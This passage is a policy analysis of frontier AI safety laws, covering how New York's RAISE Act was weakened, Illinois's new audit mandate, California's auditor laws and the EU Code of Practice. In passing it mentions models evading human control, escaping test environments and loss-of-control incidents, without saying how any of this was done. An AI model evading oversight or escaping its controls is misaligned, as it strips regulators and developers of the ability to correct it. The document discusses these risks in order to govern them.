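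The March bill would also have required a developer to hire an outside auditor every year, give that auditor its unredacted documents and publish the auditor's report. A separate section would have barred retaliation against employees who warned the company or the attorney general about a substantial risk of critical harm, even if the company was obeying the law. It defined employees to include contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on such risks, two groups that SB 53 does not protect.

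Lawmakers themselves cut the whistleblower protections and the audit from the bill, six months before the governor's changes. On May 12, Whistleblower Network News' *New York's Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers* (2025) still described the protections as part of the bill. Neither provision appears in the June bill, the Senate's amended print, which passed the Senate on June 12 by what IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk* called a near-unanimous vote.

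Removing the whistleblower section mattered less than it seems because New York's general whistleblower statute, section 740 of the Labor Law, already covers much of what the March bill offered. It protects employees, former employees and many independent contractors who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of law or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. But the statute mainly helps people who work in New York, and most frontier developers have their headquarters in California.

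The June bill also made developers less responsible for what other people did with their models. The March bill held a developer responsible if its activities had made the harm substantially easier or more likely. The June bill did so only if those activities were a substantial factor in the harm, the other person's conduct was a foreseeable result, and better design or safeguards could reasonably have prevented it.

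But the ban on deployment survived. Because the June bill defined "deploy" to include using a model, the ban also covered a company's internal use, except for training, development and evaluation. *RTFB the RAISE Act*, a close reading published that month, called the measure "centrally a transparency bill." That is a fair description of most of its provisions, but the one-sentence ban was the only provision that would have let a court overrule a company's own opinion of its model.

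### What the governor changed

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, under an arrangement that is common in Albany. She reportedly signed the text lawmakers had passed in June, and they agreed in return to approve her changes when they came back in January, according to A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety And Education Act*. Bores introduced the agreed replacement on January 6, and Hochul signed it on March 27, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Counsel Stack's *New York § 1424 (Scope)* (2026), a copy of one section of the state code, lists the June text as effective on March 19, so on paper New York had a ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous AI models for the eight days before Hochul signed the replacement.

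Hochul explained the changes in a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She wrote that the June bill would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity." The libertarian Reason Foundation's *New York's RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* had made the related complaint that the bill gave the attorney general too much discretion.

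This argument has some merit. The June bill never defined an unreasonable risk or an appropriate safeguard, and a company could have learned what they meant only by being sued. Courts often apply standards of that kind in negligence cases, but they have centuries of precedent for other negligence cases and none for frontier models. But the replacement is more specific only about paperwork. Like SB 53, it lets each company set its own danger thresholds, so it is no clearer than the June bill about how safe a model has to be.

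The final column of this table follows the text of the replacement, as introduced in the New York State Assembly (2026).

| Provision | March 2025 bill | June 2025 bill | Final act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky models | Deployment illegal if it creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Same | No ban; developer publishes how it reviews risks before deployment |
| Outside audit | Every year, with a published report | None | None; developer describes its use of outside evaluators |
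| Whistleblowers | Own section, including contractors and advisers | None | None |
| Who has the full duties | Developers that have spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models | Same | Frontier developers with yearly revenue above $500 million |
| Maximum fine | 5% of total training compute cost, then 15% for repeat violations | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
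| Court orders against a developer | Yes | Yes | Not provided |
| Unredacted safety plan | Attorney general may read it | Attorney general and state emergency officials may read it | Developer keeps it for five years; no right of access |
| Incidents to report within 72 hours | Events that demonstrably raise the risk of critical harm | Same, plus critical harm itself | Mostly events that have already caused death, injury or catastrophe |
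| Registration | None | None | Required, with renewal at least every two years |
| Specialized regulator | None | None | Office in the Department of Financial Services |

The maximum fines for large companies fell at every stage. A developer that had spent $2 billion on computing for its frontier models would have faced up to $100 million for a first violation under the March bill, $10 million under the June bill and $1 million under the final act. For a developer that had spent less than $200 million, the June bill raised the maximum, because the March bill had set it at 5 percent of that spending. The final act's fines apply only to large frontier developers. Smaller companies must still publish basic facts about their models and report critical safety incidents, but the section on violations sets no penalty for failing to do so.

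Switching from computing costs to revenue created the same gap as in California for well-funded laboratories with few sales. The replacement also dropped a clause about distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. The June bill would have covered a distilled model that cost more than $5 million in computing, even if its own training used far fewer than 10^26 operations.

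Some changes were stricter on the companies. The final act follows SB 53 in counting more than 50 casualties as catastrophic, down from 100, and in naming evasion of human control as a danger in its own right. It also adopts SB 53's requirement for regular summaries of the risks from internal use, which neither earlier bill included.

### The deadline and the register

New York gives a developer 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California gives 15 days. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has happened or learns enough to reasonably believe one has, so a company cannot gain time by leaving its internal inquiry unfinished. Both states have a 24-hour rule for emergencies, so New York's shorter deadline matters most for incidents that are already over.

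The final act's reporting deadline also applies to fewer events than the June bill's 72-hour deadline did. Suppose thieves copy a frontier model's weights, but nobody has yet used them to hurt anyone. Under the June bill, the developer would have had to report the theft within 72 hours if it demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. Under the final act, as under SB 53, the developer doesn't have to report the theft until it has injured or killed someone, when the state can do much less about it.

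New York's definition of an incident is so close to California's that New York might also have found OpenAI's accidental attack on Hugging Face to be below the threshold. Speed is valuable, but New York got it by accepting California's narrow definition.

New York's other addition is a registration requirement. *Large frontier developer disclosure* (New York State Senate, 2026), section 1428 of the General Business Law, bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement lists the company's name, addresses, three contacts and major owners. A privately held company must list everyone who owns at least 5 percent of it. The state publishes a list of the companies that have filed.

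Section 1428 requires registration, the milder option in the "licensing or registration requirements" that OpenAI's Sam Altman suggested in writing. It differs from the licensing he discussed before the Senate in 2023 because an agency can refuse a license, whereas section 1428 contains no safety condition on which New York could refuse a filing. A developer that files accurate paperwork is entitled to operate even if its model is alarming. The fine for failing to register is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a full year, although the attorney general might also be able to treat the missing statement as a violation with a penalty of up to $1 million.

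### What DIGIT can do

In January 2026, Hochul announced the new regulator, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, or DIGIT. Bloomberg Government's *Gov. Hochul Unveils New AI Watchdog Agency as NY Tech Laws Mount* (2026) described it as the enforcer of a range of state AI rules. DIGIT is part of the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers.

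DIGIT's powers over frontier developers come from Article 44-B of the General Business Law, which contains the RAISE Act. It receives incident reports from companies and the public, as well as the summaries on internal use. It can pass them to other agencies and must consider sending them to the attorney general. Large developers pay its costs in proportionate shares, which should make it less dependent on each year's state budget. From 2028 it must publish an annual report, with any changes to the law it recommends. If the federal government adopts incident-reporting rules that are at least as strict, DIGIT may let companies follow those and send New York a copy.

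Section 1429 gives DIGIT its most important power, which is to write regulations, including "additional reporting or publication requirements." Examples in the section include follow-up information after an incident and the delivery of safety frameworks to the office. DIGIT could therefore restore some of what was cut from the June bill without new legislation. For instance, it might require companies to report stolen weights before anybody is hurt, or to report tests in which a model escapes its environment.

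A developer could object that lawmakers had already chosen which incidents to include and that DIGIT cannot overrule them. New York's highest court has struck down rules for exceeding an agency's authority, including New York City's limit on large sugary drinks in 2014. DIGIT would have a stronger case because the act expressly allows further reporting requirements, but a company with enough at stake would probably still sue.

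Under Section 1429, DIGIT can demand more information but cannot impose prohibitions, so it cannot restore the ban on risky deployment by regulation. The act also doesn't let it inspect a laboratory or order a test. As in California, the attorney general brings any lawsuits.

Eden (2026) pointed out in *New York's RAISE Act* that the attorney general has no practical way to get records or fines from a Chinese developer that has no US presence, even if New Yorkers use its models. American frontier companies can't avoid the law so easily.

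### Preparing for January 1

DIGIT was still very small in autumn 2026. On September 21, Hochul announced its first full-time employee, deputy director Marc Gilman (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Gilman previously headed compliance at an AI security company and will oversee the law's rollout. The registration portal opened on November 10, leaving developers just over seven weeks to file.

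That day Hochul also launched the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University, saying "the stakes are too high to simply take AI companies at their word." According to the governor's announcement, *Gov Launches New AI Research Institute* (SUNY, 2026), the center will bring together more than 80 researchers from across the state to test advanced AI systems and evaluate safety frameworks. They will use Empire AI, a $500 million public-private computing project. Greg Morrisett of Cornell Tech and Jeannette Wing of Columbia University are the interim directors.

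The center could do some of the checking that the dropped audit would have done. Its specialists could easily point out the weakness of a framework full of phrases such as "where appropriate", and DIGIT has no comparable staff. But Article 44-B gives the center no right to see unreleased models or internal records, so its researchers can study only what companies publish and sell unless the companies cooperate. The March bill would have given auditors a legal right to see unredacted documents.

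Attorney General Letitia James announced the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement and Transparency Unit on November 17. It will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act under Cristy Phillips, formerly special counsel in the office's Economic Justice Division, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026). Besides catastrophic risk, the unit will deal with digital scams, chatbots that respond badly to suicidal users, and intimate images made with AI. Because those cases will have identifiable victims, they may well take up most of its time.

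James had already invited AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices anonymously through the office's whistleblower portal, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026), a Fingerlakes1.com staff report. The invitation partly makes up for the missing section of the RAISE Act, since a state that cannot inspect laboratories needs people inside them to report problems.

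### Are the incident reports secret?

Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), a post on a blog critical of the industry, objects that the state will keep those reports from the public. This is accurate, since Section 1422 exempts critical safety incident reports from the state's Freedom of Information Law, including copies that DIGIT sends to other agencies. The March and June bills had no such clause; the governor's changes added it. California's law has the same exemption.

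The act does not directly justify the exemption, but the surrounding provisions show what worried its drafters. When DIGIT shares a report, it may weigh trade secrets, public safety, a developer's cybersecurity and national security, and it must leave information that would compromise any of these out of its annual report. The concern is reasonable, because a report on how a model got past its controls could serve as instructions for an attacker, and companies that expect their reports to become public will write as little as they can.

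These reasons support withholding some passages, but not every report in full. The Freedom of Information Law already allows agencies to withhold trade secrets and records whose release could endanger someone's life or would weaken computer security. Without the special exemption, DIGIT would have had to decide what to black out, and a requester could have challenged that decision in court.

The public instead gets an annual report of anonymized, combined information, which isn't due until 2028. An incident in the first week of January 2027 could remain unknown to the public for about a year. Because the law covers so few companies, DIGIT may have to leave out many details to keep them anonymous. The safety frameworks and the reports on new models will be public, but companies write those before any incident occurs.

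In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) proposed that New York share the confidential reports securely with other states through an existing platform for financial regulators. That would help officials elsewhere notice a pattern, but voters and independent researchers still couldn't check how well the officials had responded.

### A weaker text with a permanent office

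The RAISE Act lost more of its content than it kept. It no longer includes the audit, the whistleblower section or the ban on risky deployment, and the maximum fine for a first violation is a tenth of what the legislature approved in June. Hochul's statement at the signing, quoted by Government Technology, called the result "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states," but that unity came from replacing New York's text with California's. If the June bill had been left unchanged, it would have given the AI safety community considerably more influence over what companies may do.

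The June bill probably could not have become law unchanged. Hochul could have vetoed it, as Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, and the lawmakers who accepted the deal evidently preferred a reduced law to that risk. The June bill also relied on the attorney general to recognize an unreasonable risk without help from a specialized regulator. Because the state lacked the expertise to enforce the bill's ban, it might have restrained companies less than its wording suggests.

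DIGIT, by contrast, is the kind of dedicated AI regulator that the Future of Life Institute's open letter requested in 2023, and that SB 53 did not create. Because the office has its own income and a duty to recommend amendments, it can keep attention on AI regulation after news coverage fades, and later legislators can build on it. Gounardes and Assemblymember Jordan Wright already tried to do so in late October 2026, when they introduced a bill that StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) describes as a major expansion of the law. The bill would let DIGIT limit the computing power that developers use for training when necessary to reduce catastrophic risks, and let the attorney general ask a court to stop a model's deployment in New York. It would also cover companies that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier models over three years, whatever their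 revenue.

That bill is only a proposal, but Governor Hochul, who weakened the first one, has also moved toward stricter rules. In September she raised the possibility of requiring an AI "kill switch," and in November she said AI regulation would be a key topic of the next State of the State address (Wilson 2026, *AI regulation will be a key topic in State of the State*). This counts against Anton Leicht's warning that state safety bills would tie the movement to an unpopular cause.

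For now, the amended RAISE Act gives AI safety less influence over companies' conduct than the June bill would have, but a better chance of gaining more later. That chance depends heavily on section 1429. If DIGIT never uses that section, New York will have little more than California's law with a shorter deadline and a register.

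## Independent audits: dropped in 2025, enacted in 2026

New York lawmakers cut an annual outside audit requirement from the RAISE Act in spring 2025, and California lawmakers cut one from SB 53 that summer. On July 6, 2026, Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, which includes such a requirement. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at Skadden (2026), notes that Illinois is the third state with a frontier safety law and the first to require audits of frontier developers.

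Illinois took most of the text of California's law, often word for word, and added independent audits, the most important check that California had removed in 2025. Critics of compromise fear that weak laws satisfy legislators and leave them with no interest in restoring what was cut, but the Illinois law is evidence against this.

States have used three tools that news reports often confuse. A mandatory audit requires a developer to let an outside body check whether it follows its safety framework. Accreditation means the state decides who is qualified to do the checking. Voluntary verification lets a developer choose whether to hire an approved checker. Only a mandatory audit guarantees that someone will examine a company that would prefer to avoid it.

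### How Illinois got its audit

Representative Daniel Didech proposed an annual audit in 2025, in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act*, which did not become law. The next attempt was SB 315, which LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) shows had been idle since April 2025 under the title "Business-Tech." Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed the first of four amendments on May 11, 2026, and by May 29 the bill had passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0. The co-sponsors included the Republican leaders of both chambers, which fits poorly with Anton Leicht's 2025 argument that Republicans treat AI safety as a Biden cause.

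OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, according to the Daily Herald. OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reported that the company now saw the three similar state laws as the start of a de facto national standard, an approach it called "reverse federalism."

The companies' support makes Illinois weaker evidence of the AI safety community's strength than the vote suggests, because the community did not have to defeat them. The requirement was also fairly easy for them to accept, since the auditor checks a company against a framework that the company wrote, and large developers can easily afford the fee. Still, companies kept the same provision out of two state laws in 2025, and the two best-known developers endorsed it in 2026.

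### What the law requires

Illinois's SB 315, now called the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year. It defines these developers by the same thresholds California uses. The requirement starts on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later.

The auditor may be any third party with "demonstrated competence," including experience employing or contracting people who understand the safety of frontier models. Illinois does not approve or register auditors. The auditor and the company it audits may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The work must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices," a phrase from financial accounting, where the standards took decades to develop. Safety frameworks have no agreed equivalent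 yet, so the first few auditors will largely set the standard themselves.

The audit covers section 10 of the act. That section repeats SB 53's duties on safety frameworks, reports on new models, internal use and false statements. Incident reporting is in a different section, so the act doesn't expressly require an auditor to check whether the company reported every incident it should have, though the framework must describe how the company identifies and responds to incidents.

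Auditors have a right to all materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. The company may insist that they read sensitive documents on its premises and take no notes or copies. Their report must cover:

- whether the company has substantially complied, and any material deviations, with reasons and recommendations
- the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority
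- the audit's methods, the information reviewed, the people involved and their conflicts of interest.

The lead auditor signs the report. Within 30 days of receiving it, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. Officials can also ask for access to the report, but the act lets the company keep its redactions. The auditor may therefore learn things that the state does not, unless the attorney general obtains them through an investigation.

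A company that skips the audit or breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for a later one. These penalties apply only to developers, so a careless auditor faces no fine under this act, though it risks its reputation and perhaps a lawsuit under other law.

The act also allows Illinois to let companies comply with a federal rule instead of its own, but only if the federal rule requires at least substantially equivalent independent audits. New York's similar clause sets a condition only on incident reporting. The Illinois condition protects the audit requirement if Congress or an agency sets a standard and leaves state law in place, but not if a federal statute overrides state laws outright.

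### One audit from start to finish

Halden, the imaginary company that skipped its biologists' test under California's law, shows what an audit would add. In its framework, Halden still promises four weeks of testing by outside biologists before each release.

In March 2028, Halden hires an audit firm called Marlow for a flat fee of $1.5 million. A bonus for a favorable report would be illegal. Neither company owns any part of the other. Marlow's staff know how to test internal controls but lack technical expertise, so it contracts two biosecurity specialists and an engineer who has evaluated frontier models.

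The team reads the unredacted framework in a locked room at Halden's offices and lists every checkable promise. For the promise about biologists, it asks for the contracts, the dated test results and the minutes of each release decision. Halden has released three models during the period. The biologists had four weeks with two of them and eleven days with the third. A manager explains that a competitor was about to launch a similar product.

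Marlow must decide whether one short test out of three is a material deviation, and whether Halden has still "substantially complied." The act defines neither term. Marlow decides that the deviation is material. In its report, it describes the deviation, includes the manager's explanation and recommends that nobody be able to approve a release until the biologists sign off. The lead auditor signs the report and delivers it on November 1. Halden must publish it with a summary by December 1. Halden may redact details of the biological tests for public safety, but must describe what kind of information it removed and why.

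The attorney general can read about the short test and sue Halden for up to $1 million for failing to comply with its own framework. Under SB 53 the same conduct would be just as illegal, but officials would probably not hear of it unless an employee told them. The audit therefore makes Halden much more likely to be caught, though it changes the company's duties little.

The penalties give a company an incentive to skip an audit that would uncover several violations. Suppose Halden knows an audit would uncover four. If a court treated them as successive, the maximum penalty would be $1 million for the first and $3 million for each of the others, or $10 million in total. Skipping the audit would cost at most $1 million the first time. But a missing report is easy to notice and would give the attorney general a good reason to investigate everything else. For a company with $3 billion in revenue,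 publicity and the risk of an investigation probably matter more than either penalty.

Marlow cannot stop a release, and it would have had nothing to report if Halden's framework had promised testing only "where appropriate." The March 2025 version of the RAISE Act paired a similar audit with a ban on unreasonably risky deployment. The Illinois law restores almost all of that audit but not the ban. It passes the content test on this one demand and will pass the force test once the duty begins in 2028. Nobody has yet made a serious attempt to repeal the duty, so its survival is untested.

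### California's laws on auditors

On September 9, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two AI auditing bills. Neither requires any frontier developer to undergo an audit. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reported that OpenAI supported both bills and the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them.

AB 1405 requires California's Government Operations Agency to set up a public registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029, according to the legislative digests in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in the state without registering. The agency can investigate complaints, remove auditors from the registry and refer them to the attorney general.

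A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. If Halden hires someone to check its compliance with SB 53, that person will have to register, even though Halden didn't have to hire anyone. Another new California law, SB 1119, does require independent audits, but of child safety at companion chatbot operators, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). California was therefore willing to order audits in 2026, but for a danger with more visible victims than those SB 53 addresses.

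SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, creates a higher status for auditors who can show expertise in judging the risks of AI systems. The final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) calls them independent verification organizations. By January 1, 2028, the agency must decide how auditors apply for this status, what qualifies them and when it can suspend them. It must also convene working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies and "AI safety experts," so the AI safety community is guaranteed a role in writing the criteria.

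Under Section 8898.4, no one has to hire such an organization or undergo an audit to develop or operate AI in California. A developer's main legal reason to volunteer is that, if someone sues it over harm from its model, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law will be relevant, though not conclusive, evidence.

An earlier version of SB 813 would have done more. A California State Assembly committee analysis describes a version with a state AI standards and safety commission, and audits against an "advanced safety standard" as well as existing law. The Business Software Alliance wrote that amendments of August 24 had removed the commission and the instructions to develop state standards. The Senate approved the final bill six days later, 37 to 0. The deleted standard could have let an auditor judge a model by something other than the developer's own promises. Compared with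 the earlier version, the final bill fails the content test. On force, it binds auditors who want the state's approval but does not bind developers.

| Law | Kind of measure | Who must act | Starts | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Mandatory audit | Large frontier developers hire an auditor every year | January 1, 2028 | Developer pays up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
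| California AB 1405 | Compulsory registration of auditors | Anyone who sells or conducts covered audits | January 1, 2029 | Auditor loses its registration and may face the attorney general |
| California SB 813 | Accreditation for voluntary verification | State sets criteria; auditors may apply | Criteria due by January 1, 2028 | Auditor loses its designation |

The two states' laws complement each other, perhaps unintentionally. Illinois requires audits but has no system for approving auditors. California is building such a system, although it doesn't require frontier safety audits itself. A developer in San Francisco could therefore meet the Illinois requirement by hiring an organization that California has designated. The timing is poor, however, because the Illinois requirement takes effect on the day California's criteria are due, a year before California's registry has to open.

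WilmerHale counts California as the third state with a verification law, after Connecticut and Virginia. It describes all three as having a state-recognized auditing framework that includes independent verification organizations. These laws give auditing an official status, but the California example shows why the number of such laws is a poor measure of how many developers will face an audit.

### Michigan, Massachusetts and the failed bills

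Illinois remains the only state to require independent audits. Michigan's House Bill 4668, which Republican representative Sarah Lightner introduced in June 2025, would also require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year. Levi and colleagues counted only three states with frontier safety laws in July 2026, when neither Michigan nor Massachusetts had enacted one. In November, Singer and colleagues still named only New York and Illinois as having followed California. Michigan's bill will lapse if the legislature does not pass it before the two-year session ends in December.

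SB 1047, SB 53, the RAISE Act, Didech's bill of 2025 and the Michigan bill all included an annual audit at some stage, but none has produced one. The Illinois law is the only success in six attempts. That is a low rate, though legislators have often rejected a new kind of regulation several times before accepting it. The Illinois law also depended on favorable conditions, including the companies' support and two existing laws to copy. It shows that a diluted law can lead to a stronger one, but not that this usually happens.

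### The argument over audits

BSA has argued since 2025 that audits are premature. A California State Assembly analysis from that year reports BSA's concern that audits are costly and the auditing industry is still developing. BSA made the same argument about SB 813 in an August 2026 letter. Supporters of the state laws partly agree. Singer and colleagues say California still needs, among other things, a stronger evaluation and assessment ecosystem, and MultiState says the Illinois delay until 2028 gives roughly a year and a half to build the expertise.

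The audits require few people because so few companies qualify. If ten companies qualify and each audit takes eight specialists three months, the total is 240 person-months, or 20 people working full-time for a year. Research groups such as METR, which investigated the Hugging Face attack, already do related work. Few firms would train auditors without the paying customers that a legal duty creates, so waiting for the industry to mature before requiring audits could mean waiting indefinitely.

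It will be harder to find 20 people who understand frontier models and do not depend on the companies that build them. The field is small, as contributors' later jobs show. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, Dean Ball of its advisory group has joined OpenAI, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar has joined Anthropic, and Michael Chen has joined the California office that receives incident reports. These moves are not improper, but an auditor who hopes for a similar job may hesitate to write a damning report about a company that might hire them.

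An early version of AB 1405 prohibited auditors from taking a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The final law forbids them to seek or accept a job with the company only while they are taking part in the audit, so they could start work there within days of finishing it. It also bans relationships that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence.

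Payment creates a similar conflict, because the developer chooses and pays the auditor and can replace it the next year. Financial auditing works the same way. Its best-known failure is Arthur Andersen, which earned about $52 million from Enron in 2000, more than half of it for services other than the audit. In 2002 Congress responded by barring auditors from selling most consulting services to the public companies they audit, requiring lead partners to rotate and creating a board to inspect audit firms. Illinois bans financial interests and results-based fees, but it does not expressly ban consulting or require rotation, and no public body inspects the auditors' work.

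Defenders can reply that client-paid audits still find many errors, and that the Illinois report makes conflicts public by naming the people involved. Publication also gives auditors a reputation to protect, since outsiders can later compare a clean report with what went wrong. These points reasonably support having audits, but they are a weak case for omitting safeguards that accountants have had to follow for more than twenty years.

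The most serious objection is that an Illinois auditor measures a company against standards the company wrote. A developer with a strict framework can fail its audit while a more dangerous competitor with a vague framework passes. The published results could then make the competitor look safer and encourage the stricter developer to weaken its promises before the next audit.

The auditor must also assess internal controls and describe its methods. It could therefore report that a promise to test "where appropriate" was too vague to audit, which would embarrass the company more than the wording does now. The act also bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, whatever the framework contains. But neither provision allows an auditor to fail a company for accepting too much risk. That would require a public standard like the one California deleted from SB 813, or a legal ban on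 unreasonable risk like the one in SB 1047. The AI safety community has regained independent audits, but not yet the rules it wanted companies audited against. The EU's code of practice also provides for outside evaluation, backed by a regulator.

BSA's remaining complaint, according to Xinhua, is that a California system could add to regulatory fragmentation while national and international standards are still developing. SB 813 directs the agency to align its criteria with existing audit standards where practicable and to accept reports prepared for substantially similar requirements. Illinois copied most of its definitions from California. Fragmentation would become a real burden if many states required separate audits with different rules, but so far only one state requires audits.

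### Evaluators inside the companies

On December 7, 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who had questioned in August whether companies were complying with SB 53, introduced AB 1, a bill that would go well beyond the Illinois audit. It would place "state-assigned embedded evaluators" at large frontier developers, according to her *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026). The advocacy groups Secure AI Project and Encode co-sponsor the bill.

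The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a similar arrangement when it posts resident inspectors at nuclear plants. An annual auditor reconstructs events from documents months later, when the model may already have millions of users. An evaluator who is present when Halden cuts its four-week test to eleven days could report the change before the release. Having the state assign evaluators would also stop a developer from choosing a lenient one. A danger would remain, because inspectors who spend years alongside a company's staff can come to share their outlook.

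AB 1 would require developers to assess models for catastrophic risk before using them internally as well as before releasing them. The Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders to contain a critical safety incident, and developers would have to report incidents within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk. The bill would expand the definition of an incident to include the loss-of-control events of summer 2026. It would also define a large developer as one that spends more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development, so the main duties would also cover well-funded laboratories with few sales.

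AB 1 was one of more than a dozen AI bills that California legislators introduced that day. Focal News' *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (2026) reported that Newsom and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra had both expressed support for new measures. That is not a promise to sign AB 1, which would require far more of companies than an audit.

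## The EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

The European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice on July 10, 2025. The code sets a common standard for what companies should promise, including outside evaluation, whereas an Illinois auditor will check each company against promises it wrote itself. An EU regulator can also demand the evaluation results. Companies choose whether to sign the code, but they must comply with the law behind it, the EU AI Act.

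### The Act, the Code and the AI Office

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Much of it deals with particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. Its rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, to any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it is based. All these companies must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

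The Act adds heavier duties for developers of models with *systemic risk*, meaning models so capable that they could cause large-scale harm across the EU. It presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in California and New York. The developer must notify the Commission but may argue that its model does not pose systemic risk. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold.

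Article 55 requires developers of these models to evaluate them, including with adversarial tests; to assess and mitigate systemic risks; to report serious incidents "without undue delay"; and to protect the models and their physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity. It doesn't specify how thorough an evaluation has to be or how much risk is too much.

The Code fills in those details in three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only the last concerns Article 55. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, called that chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models.

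The AI Office, part of the Commission, enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, it can demand information from a company and fine it for not answering or for giving a misleading answer. If the information is insufficient, or if the Act's Scientific Panel of independent experts issues an alert, the office can evaluate a model itself and request access to it, including the source code. The Commission can then require the company to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

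The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). For Halden, the imaginary developer with $3 billion in revenue, that would be about $90 million, compared with $1 million per violation under California's SB 53.

### What a signature changes

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, promises signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty, because they can show compliance with the Act by following the Code. They also get a seat on a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that discusses how to apply the Code. If the Commission fines a signatory, the Act requires it to take the company's commitments under the Code into account.

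The Code states that adhering to it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act, so the Commission can still fine a signatory for breaching the Act. It cannot fine a company for breaking the Code alone. SB 53, by contrast, makes it illegal for a developer to break its own safety framework. The difference may be small in practice, because a signatory that abandons part of the Code must find another way to prove that it meets Article 55.

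A company that refuses to sign the code has the same duties as one that signs. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says such a company must show compliance "through other means," which probably involves more paperwork and more questions from the AI Office.

### The Safety and Security chapter, step by step

Nine independent experts wrote the chapter, including Yoshua Bengio, who had also publicly supported SB 1047. Its ten commitments cover a model's life from planning to retirement and turn practices from companies' own frameworks into common requirements (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, 2025).

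A signatory must first write a safety framework, finishing it within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model and at least two weeks before release. The framework describes how the company will assess and mitigate risks, when it will test models during development, and when it expects its models to reach the next level of risk. The company must review the framework at least once a year and give the AI Office an unredacted copy, whereas officials in New York and California have no right to one.

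Next, the company identifies the risks its model might pose. It has to consider risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, and decide which could be systemic. Whatever it concludes, it must also assess four specified risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control of a model
- cyber offence, such as sophisticated attacks on critical infrastructure
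- harmful manipulation, the strategic distortion of people's beliefs or behavior on a large scale.

For each systemic risk, the company then describes how the harm could occur, evaluates the model and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. Evaluators need enough time, computing power and access to bring out the model's full capabilities. The Code also expects testers from outside the company to evaluate the model, with two exemptions.

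The first covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already gone through the process. The second covers a company that could not find qualified evaluators despite an early search, for example through a public call open for 20 business days. The company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

Suppose Halden has signed the Code and plans to release a model on March 1, but its outside biologists are busy until April. Halden may release the model without outside testing if it started looking for other evaluators in November and found none, but it can't use this exemption if it only started looking in mid-February. It could still avoid outside testing by showing that the new model is no more dangerous than its last one. Halden would make that comparison itself, though the AI Office could question the result. The supply of qualified testers is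 uncertain. The AI Office held a workshop on what skills and independence to require of them and published the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

The company must then decide whether the risk is acceptable. It defines measurable tiers for each risk, mainly in terms of capabilities, and includes at least one tier that the model has not reached. Halden's lower biological tier might cover models that can explain what is in textbooks, and the next tier models that can guide a person with a biology degree through making a known pathogen. Halden has to say which tiers it considers acceptable and leave a safety margin. If the risk is unacceptable, it may not proceed with development, release or use until it has made the risk acceptable.

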